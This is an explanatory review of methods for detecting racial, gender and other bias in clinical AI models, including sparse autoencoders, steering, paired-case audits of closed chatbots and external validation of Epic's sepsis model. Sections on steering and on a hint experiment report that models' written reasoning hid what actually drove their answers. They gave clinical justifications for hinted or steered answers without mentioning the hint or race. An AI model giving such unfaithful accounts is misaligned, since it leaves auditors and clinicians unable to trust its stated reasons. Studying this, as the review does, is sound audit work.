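Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used the same approach to look for racial bias in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and a ready-made autoencoder for its middle layer, and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each summary. Then they trained a logistic regression to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White, though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

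In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African American". On its own, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But some of the passages that activated it most strongly were about cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

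A heat map over the words of a note might have shown that "cocaine" influenced an answer, but not that the model represents cocaine partly with the same feature as Black identity. Finding this shared feature, like training a successful probe, does not show that the feature affects any answer.

### Turning the feature up

Steering tests for such an effect. Ahsan and Wallace increased the strength of the Black feature, r, and rebuilt the activations from the altered list:

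z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α × z_max

h′ = Dz′ + b

Here z_max is the strength of the most active feature for that input, and α is the fraction of z_max added to the Black feature. If z_max is 100 and α is 0.03, the Black feature rises by 3 and all the others stay the same. The researchers used an α of 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one.

The researchers then asked each model whether the patients in 500 hospital notes were at risk of becoming belligerent. Each model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and give its reasoning.

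| | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "yes" answers, Black feature | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in the share of "yes" answers, White feature | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Outputs that called the patient Black after steering with the Black feature | 100% | 78% |

A rise of 0.51 means that the answer changed from "no" to "yes" for about half of all the patients. The White feature had a very different effect, but the two tests differed. The researchers found no feature in the middle layers that responded only to White people, since the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They had to use later layers, and in the larger model a much larger α.

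The size of the effect is also hard to attribute to race alone. The feature responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so turning it up may add violence as well as race to the model's representation of the patient. The experiment is good evidence that the model associates race with violence, but it does not measure how much the word "Black" in an ordinary note would change the answer.

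Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, raise two further problems with this kind of experiment. The first is that an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so replacing h with the rebuilt version also discards whatever the autoencoder missed. Adding only the change avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

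The other problem is that an edit can change the answer through an activation that normally has no effect. Suppose the answer depends on two activations, answer = 0h₁ + 5h₂, where h₁ is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and h₂ is always 0. This model ignores race. But if an investigator steers it by pushing the activations along a direction that changes both h₁ and h₂, the answer changes, because h₂ is no longer 0. Patching in all the activations from a Black patient's run would leave h₂ at 0 and the answer unchanged. A successful steering experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour than it appears.

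### What the written reasoning left out

The belligerence experiment also tested whether a model's written explanation reveals the influence of race. Ahsan and Wallace had changed the answers by steering the models, so they knew the cause. They searched the reasoning in the steered outputs for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none in either model.

In the published example, the unsteered model answered "no" and explained that nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American, as the prompt required, and answered "yes" because the patient was under stress and taking medication for a mental health condition. Someone checking this reasoning for racial bias would have found only clinical observations. A keyword search could miss indirect references to race, but it found none of the terms, so the reasoning probably didn't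 often acknowledge race.

### Turning the feature off

If a feature carries a biased association, switching it off might repair the model. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients, generating 500 cases for each condition. For comparison, they left the feature on and instructed the model to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the feature off |
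|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off worked better than the instruction every time. The researchers then turned to more realistic tasks. They took real notes, inserted either "African-American" or "white", and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also used written scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. For each case they computed

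logit difference = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

which is the log odds of "yes" against "no", and subtracted the result for the White patient from the result for the Black one. A fair model would score about 0, because nothing else in the case differed.

Both models were biased on every task tested. The gap was 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 0.51 for fibroids. A gap of 0.51 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%. In the pain scenarios, the smaller model favoured Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one disfavoured them by 0.20.

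This time the researchers switched off every feature they could find related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This made no difference in three of the five tests. In the other two, the gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure. Repeating the edit in five layers did not help. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the tests, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, shifting the model towards "yes" for White patients.

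Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is concentrated in a few features when the task is simple, but mixed with clinical concepts when the model has to process a whole note. If so, removing the bias in the second case would also remove medical information. An auditor would still have to decide whether a feature for a pregnancy complication, for example, was acting as a proxy for race, which is what the autoencoder was supposed to show.

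### When "vehicle maintenance" means a heart valve

An auditor who searches a model's features for bias depends on the features' labels. Neuronpedia, a public collection of features, labels one feature in the smaller Gemma model "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". Ahsan and Wallace found that this feature responded to aortic valve replacements and tube changes in discharge summaries. The label was reasonable for the general text it was based on, where the feature responded to the replacement of parts. Another feature, supposedly about highway development, responded to "bypass" and other terms for blood flow.

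The researchers therefore had a larger language model write new labels from medical text. For each feature, the model received the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly and ten that did not activate it. Because a label may describe only the examples it was based on, the researchers then tested whether each label could be used to predict which other passages would activate the feature.

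*MedConcept* (2026) automatically names the features of a model for three-dimensional scans by matching each one to the most similar term in a list of anatomical and disease terms from a standard medical vocabulary. This avoids labels about cars, but it could cause a worse problem in a search for hidden bias. The list has no entry for a scanner or a portable machine, so a feature that responds to one could receive the name of a disease. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that features in several image models correspond to anatomy, which is encouraging, but shortcuts are by definition among the features that correspond to something else.

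### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes?

Training an autoencoder and labelling thousands of features take far more work than training a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra work improves classification. They collected 113 tasks in which a classifier used a language model's activations to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus a probe on autoencoder features.

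With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was the best choice for only 14 tasks, and adding it to the available options slightly lowered the average result on the test data. It brought no consistent gain when data were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. It often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong method for comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and they made further basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

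Autoencoders may also miss most of the features a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. If this holds for real models, failing to find a feature for race is very weak evidence that a model does not represent race.

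Defenders of the method can reply that these comparisons start with a known target. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a probe for such cases, and consider an autoencoder better suited to discovering concepts or investigating many questions about the same model. The Gemma study falls in between. Ahsan and Wallace set out to find race, for which a probe would have been enough, but the autoencoder also led them to references to cocaine and prison. A race probe applied to one word at a time might have highlighted the same words. They compared their edits with written instructions but not with such a probe, so it remains unclear whether they needed the autoencoder.

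### Race in single neurons

Researchers can also examine the model's own neurons, the individual units of the MLP, without training an autoencoder. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race on three open language models, then looked for neurons whose outputs point in the same direction as the probe. They identified the words that each of these neurons makes more likely. One neuron associated with Black patients in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, promoted the words "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". The neurons differed from model to model, so finding them in one model is little help in finding them in another.

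The team then had the models guess patients' race from sentences in clinical notes with only indirect clues, such as a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Making a group of Asian-related neurons work in the opposite direction corrected about 80% of the errors. This result is less impressive because the model had only three possible answers, and suppressing the usual wrong one left two. The most active neurons were not the most influential. In Llama, neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were more active than those linked to the word "Asian", but reversing them had less effect.

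Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment advice. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) show why such a test matters in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a study of mortgage decisions. They gave language models applications that differed only in names associated with race. The decisions showed no bias, but the models still represented the applicants' race, more strongly in some layers than in others.

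A model's biased associations can differ from those in its training text, so examining the text alone is not enough to find them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on hospital notes. Using 98 sentences from real notes, it measured how a patient's race and gender changed the probability the model gave to words describing behaviour and character. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the notes, rising to 80% for Black patients. The paper concludes that the model mostly amplified bias rather than inheriting it. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, so some of the bias could have come from there.

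### Following an answer through the layers

An internal view can also help correct errors when nobody knows which cue caused them. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. The answer changed for 9.7% of summaries when the disease was gout and for 53.5% when it was high blood pressure. Some of these changes may not reflect gender bias, since language models can also change their answers when someone rewords a question, as *PSF-Med* documents for questions about medical images.

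The researchers then applied the model's final readout step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It gives a provisional answer at each layer ℓ:

m_ℓ = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A positive m means the layer favours "yes". The method compares m at an early layer, where the model's answer first becomes settled, with m at the last layer. If both layers favour the same answer and the lean towards it has grown by more than 0.5, the method pushes the final output further towards that answer. If both layers favour "yes" but the lean has not grown by that much, it pushes the output towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

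For example, if m rises from 1 to 3, the software adds 1 to the final margin in favour of "yes". This can correct an error because the model's final answer sometimes differs from the one its layers favoured.

The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Across all 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For high blood pressure it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but for two diseases it rose. Choosing when to intervene mattered, because applying the correction to every summary raised the share of correct "yes" answers it made wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar limit on medical exam questions, where researchers could detect the models' failures from their activations but could not correct them by making the same adjustment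 for every question.

Sakib and colleagues' correction needs no information about the cue that misled the model, but it does not identify that cue. They learned that gender was involved by changing one word and comparing the model's answers.

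## Do a closed language model's answers and stated reasons reveal its biases?

Sakib and colleagues changed the word for a patient's gender and compared the answers. This comparison requires no access to a model's activations, so an investigator can also make it with a closed model such as ChatGPT. In a paired-case test, the investigator sends the model two descriptions of a patient that differ only in one characteristic, such as race, sex, income or housing, and compares the advice. Language models can also explain their answers, so the investigator can check whether the explanation mentions the characteristic that changed the advice.

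### Separating bias from random variation

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different advice on the same patient description from one run to the next. Suppose an auditor has descriptions of 100 White patients with headaches and asks a model whether each patient needs a CT scan. The auditor then changes "White" to "Black" and asks again, and the advice changes for 20 patients. To find out how much of this is random, the auditor also sends the original descriptions a second time, and the advice changes for 10 patients.

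| What the auditor sent the second time | Scan advised only the first time | Scan advised only the second time |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | 5 | 5 |
| The text with "Black" instead of "White" | 16 | 4 |

The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number, because an erratic model can change its advice often without favouring anybody. If race made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Of the 20 changes, 16 went against Black patients and 4 went in their favour. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time if race made no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimated effect is (16 − 4) / 100, or 12 percentage points fewer scans for Black patients.

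Most companies let programmers reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature, but some can remain. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that several companies do not guarantee identical answers even at a temperature of 0. They ran 192 cases on eight models at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and 2.5% of the diagnoses differed.

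### GPT-4's exaggerated patients

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. They first asked it to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 diseases. Of the sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. For diseases that affect both sexes about equally, such as colon cancer, it described men more often. When told to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients in every disease.

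Invented patients show what a model associates with a disease, but not whether the association affects its advice. To test that, the researchers gave GPT-4 versions of 19 teaching cases that differed only in the patient's race or sex, submitting each version 25 times. They chose cases in which race and sex should not affect the list of likely diagnoses. They excluded lower abdominal pain, for example, because its likely causes differ between men and women. In 7 of the 19 cases, changing race or sex significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

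In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first in every run for White patients, but in only 84% of runs for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

In a separate case, the researchers asked GPT-4 how important a heart stress test was, 200 times for a man and 200 times for a woman. It rated the test as highly important 141 times for the man and 115 times for the woman. A gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. With only 20 runs each, the same rates would have produced about 14 high ratings for the man and 12 for the woman, a gap that chance could easily explain.

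Some differences did not follow common stereotypes. GPT-4 agreed most strongly that a patient was exaggerating pain when the patient was a White man (3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5) and least strongly when the patient was a Black woman (2.24). No group did worse in every case, so averaging over all the cases could have hidden the differences.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency patients

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from their medical school, Mount Sinai, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

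The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

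Comparing 32 backgrounds on four questions takes 128 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant by chance even if the models treated everybody alike. The review reports that the main patterns remained after the researchers corrected for this. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that instructions to GPT-4o reduced the bias in 67% of its cases.

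Some differences between a model's answers are clinically justified. A homeless patient, for example, may need a hospital bed for an illness that others could recover from at home. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026), reviewers compared pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity, and judged that the answers should be the same for 91% of the pairs. Someone with clinical knowledge has to identify the other 9% before an auditor can count differences in the rest as bias.

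### Tests of newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, using 500 emergency cases with the same 32 patient backgrounds, plus a version that mentioned no background. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed worse on several measures.

Results published in 2026 vary widely, depending on the task and the models. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2026. They combined each image with the same patient history and changed only the stated race and sex. All three models shifted their recommendations slightly. The largest effect on treatment was in GPT-5.4, which used a five-step scale and rated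 the necessary treatment 0.052 steps more invasive for Hispanic patients than for White patients. That is equivalent to moving about one Hispanic patient in 20 up one step.

The researchers also compared two versions that gave no race or sex. One listed both fields as "Not stated", and the other left them out. GPT-5.4's rating of how invasive the treatment should be differed between the two versions for 78 of the 705 images, or 11%. Filling in a race and sex changed the rating in only 8% of comparisons. An auditor who only counted changed answers would have blamed race and sex for changes that a trivial edit to the form could produce just as often.

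The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. With no demographic details, Gemini and GPT-5.4 named an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for about 85% of the images, while Claude did so for 2.6%. Saravi and colleagues did not check which diagnoses were right, so a small racial gap does not show that the advice was correct.

Another study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise consumers. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The system advised less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports no significant effect of race or gender, although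 960 answers may be too few to reveal a difference of a few percentage points. Playing down the patient's symptoms multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7.

The format of such tests may also affect the results. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the ChatGPT Health study made the system choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. A paired test in this format still shows that an input affects the answer in the test, but the effect may be larger or smaller in a real conversation.

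### Bias in borderline cases

McCalla and colleagues found much larger effects than Saravi and colleagues, but only when the diagnosis was uncertain. They wrote 576 descriptions of clear anorexia nervosa and 576 ambiguous ones that could also suggest depression. Each began with a line giving the patient's sex, race, age, income, fluency in English and whether they lived in a city. The rest of the text was identical within each pair. They tested ten models from earlier generations, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the public and low-budget clinical tools commonly used them.

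In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. The gap between Black and White patients appeared in all ten models. For some combinations of race and sex, the results were more extreme than race or sex alone would suggest. The models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 answers about Latino men and 99 of 720 about Latina women. In every other racial group, they diagnosed it more often in men.

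An auditor who had used only the clear cases would have found no bias. A paired test therefore provides little evidence about kinds of cases the auditor did not try, and a second opinion would matter most in borderline cases.

Because nothing else in the description changed, the test shows that the changed detail caused the different answer. McCalla and colleagues point out that it cannot show why the model responded to the change. A model might associate Black patients with depression, or it might associate anorexia with other groups and choose depression as the next most likely answer. The ambiguous cases also have no agreed correct diagnosis, so the study shows that the models were inconsistent, but not which patients they misdiagnosed.

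### Race without the word

If a hospital deletes race from every note before a language model processes it, other cues in the note can still reveal the patient's race, as they did in the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied. McCalla and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which language models proposed worse psychiatric treatment when the patient's race was stated or implied.

These cues also complicate the paired test. If the auditor changes "Black" to "White" but leaves in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the model receives conflicting information, and the test may underestimate the effect of race. Changing all the cues avoids the conflict, but some of them affect the model's answers independently of race. In the eating disorder study, limited English raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by 22% and a low income raised them by 41%, with race held constant.

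An auditor can check whether notes still contain racial cues after the deletion by asking the closed model to guess each patient's race. If it does better than chance, some cues remain. Like a successful probe, this would show only that the information is available, not whether the model uses it when giving advice. Comparing the model's advice for real Black and White patients after the deletion would not show that either, because these patients also differ medically.

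### Reasons that leave out the cause

This testing would be less necessary if a model's written reasoning showed when the model had used race. This reasoning, written before or with the answer, is called a chain of thought. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

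In one experiment, each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps, depending on the model, which the researchers took as a sign that many of the stated steps did not determine the answer.

Some of these results have a more innocent explanation. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the baby had been in hospital with bacterial infections. Even without the infections, the other signs would point to the same disease. Occluding one copy of a cue in an X-ray has the same weakness when the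 image contains a second copy.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out steps helped more often than it harmed, but they compare percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 originally answered 92 of 100 questions correctly. Blanking out steps corrected 31% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected, and accuracy fell to 90%.

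The other main experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a hint naming a wrong option to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", and searched the explanations for any mention of the hint.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Acknowledged using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
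| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint. When the hint was correct, none of its 100 explanations mentioned it. The researchers searched the explanations for set phrases, which could have missed a subtle reference, but the results agreed with their own reading of a sample.

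Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who names the answer may know it. The concern is that ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations gave medical arguments for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Race can also be missing from the stated reasons, as it was when Ahsan and Wallace changed open models' answers by steering them. But some irrelevant cues have little effect. When Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose answers were all B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% to 2% of the time.

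### Reasoning that does not follow the question

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) is a broader audit of 14 models. Eleven were open, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The three closed models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers edited medical exam questions by negating a symptom, reversing its severity or changing the patient's age or sex. They checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new information and whether its answer changed.

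In one example, when "acute mountain sickness" was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. The table gives the results for the open models.

| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new information | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, but this figure alone does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good doctor might also give the same answer without mentioning a detail that made no difference.

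The answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and these are more relevant to hidden bias. The written reasoning mentioned the new information in only about one in seven of them, so someone looking there for the cause would usually not have found it. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, the model no longer treated a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as urgent after a change of age or sex. The researchers did not test race.

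They also damaged the reasoning itself, for example by deleting a step or replacing an important word, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The nine standard open models were also about as accurate when they answered without any written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points. These models apparently did not need the written reasoning to choose an answer. But the prompt still contained the original question, so they could have ignored the damaged reasoning and solved the problem again.

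The researchers saved only the closed models' final answers to the edited questions, so the 72.9% does not apply to those models. All the questions were also multiple-choice, and written reasoning may matter more when a model has to work through a long hospital record.

Advice can also contradict a medically sound explanation. The health technology publication DHInsights describes a case from the ChatGPT Health study in which the patient had symptoms of early respiratory failure. The system described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. A reader could have noticed this contradiction, but when an explanation omits the influence of race, only a comparison with another version of the case can reveal that influence.

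### When the model changes without notice

A company can replace the model behind a product's name, or change the hidden instructions it receives, without telling users. An audit then describes a system that nobody uses any more. McCalla and colleagues could not include the two Claude models in their temperature check because Anthropic had retired the versions they tested. They also used a Mistral model under a name ending in "latest", which does not identify a fixed version. Saravi and colleagues reduced the problem by recording the exact version for every request and collecting all their data within four days.

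An auditor can keep a fixed set of paired cases and resend it every month, but small sets make changes hard to detect. Suppose the auditor in the CT example repeats the test a month later, and 6 patients lose the scan when "White" becomes "Black" while 4 gain it. The gap has fallen from 12 percentage points to 2. With 100 cases, a model that had not changed would produce a shift this large about 6% of the time. The auditor would need more cases, or several runs of each, before telling a hospital that an update had removed the bias.

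## What can a hospital or regulator check when the maker keeps the model closed?

Many clinical products return only a number or a marked image, without written reasons. For example, a sepsis alarm puts a risk score in the patient's record, and a nodule detector draws a circle on a CT scan. The hospital usually can't see the model's weights or training data. What an auditor can still find out depends mainly on whether the product accepts altered cases and whether the hospital knows what later happened to the patients.

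### What each level of access allows

Occlusion, SHAP and LIME can work on a closed product, but they need many scores from it. In the chest X-ray tutorial with the planted marker, occlusion took about 225 runs per image, so mapping 100 X-rays would take 22,500. That is a serious obstacle if the maker charges per scan or the software accepts only files that come straight from the scanner. A model that runs inside the hospital's record system is even harder to query, because staff can't enter false blood pressures for a real patient. The auditor needs a separate copy of the system, filled with invented patients.

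| What the auditor can obtain | What still works | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Every method that doesn't need the training data | Checks on the training data |
| Scores for any case the auditor submits | Occlusion, SHAP, LIME, before-and-after photographs, paired cases | Gradients, Grad-CAM, probes, erasure |
| Scores the product has already given real patients, with their outcomes | AUC at this hospital, errors by group, comparisons of matched patients | Any test that alters a case |
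| Alerts or marks only, with outcomes | Counts of missed cases and false alarms, overall and by group | AUC, and any effect too small to change the alert |
| Documents only | Comparing the stated training population and labels with the hospital's own | Any test of how the product behaves |

An auditor who sees only a product's alerts, and not the scores behind them, can miss large effects. Suppose a product raises an alert when its hidden score exceeds 50, and covering a side marker lowers the score from 95 to 60. The alert remains, so the auditor records no effect, even though the marker accounted for more than a third of the score.

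Some products include their own heat map, but the maker can design these explanations to look harmless. An outside auditor also can't run the randomisation test on such a map, because the test requires changing the model's weights.

External testing, which compares a model's scores with patients' outcomes, requires the least from the maker. Researchers used it to find problems with a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were already using.

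### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the medical record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, which people could have read if they had its list of inputs and weights, but Epic kept it closed.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, using scores it had already given patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in 2018 and 2019. The evaluation covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cut-off used for alerts, the model flagged nearly one patient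 in five but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Healthcare IT News reported Epic's reply that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher cut-off does reduce false alarms, but it also misses more cases, and it can't raise the AUC.

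Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Two other Epic models also did worse than the company had reported, with an AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.73 for readmission and 0.76 instead of 0.89 for end-of-life care. Epic's index of general deterioration did about as well as reported, at 0.79 compared with 0.80.

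### Why the evaluation did not show the cause

A hospital can tell from an AUC of 0.63 that a model ranks patients poorly, but not whether the model relies on a shortcut, its training label was wrong, or the hospital's patients are harder to rank. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that offers some evidence for the last explanation. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from these patients' other symptoms.

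Singh blamed the way Epic had labelled sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little use to hospitals or patients. This explanation depended on knowing how Epic had defined sepsis, which no number of the model's scores could have revealed.

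A later study used only the scores and got closer to a cause by varying the time at which it stopped counting them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
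| Only before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria, when they suspect a serious infection. Before that order, the model did barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that its inputs reflected the clinicians' own suspicion, through tests and treatments already in the record. If so, the model was using a shortcut that can't help the patient, because the alarm goes off after the doctor has acted.

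The pattern is strong evidence that the alarm did not come early, but weaker evidence that the model used the shortcut. Patients with sepsis usually get sicker over time, so a model that used only pulse and temperature might also rank them more accurately after the culture than before it. To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator could delete the treatment entries from the same records and run the model again, but would need permission to submit altered cases. Someone with the list of weights could have looked up how many points an antibiotic order added.

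### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the original's likely faults and describes the new version as addressing the earlier concerns. The researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using scores the model produced in ordinary use.

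| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians suspected it | Cut-off that detects 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

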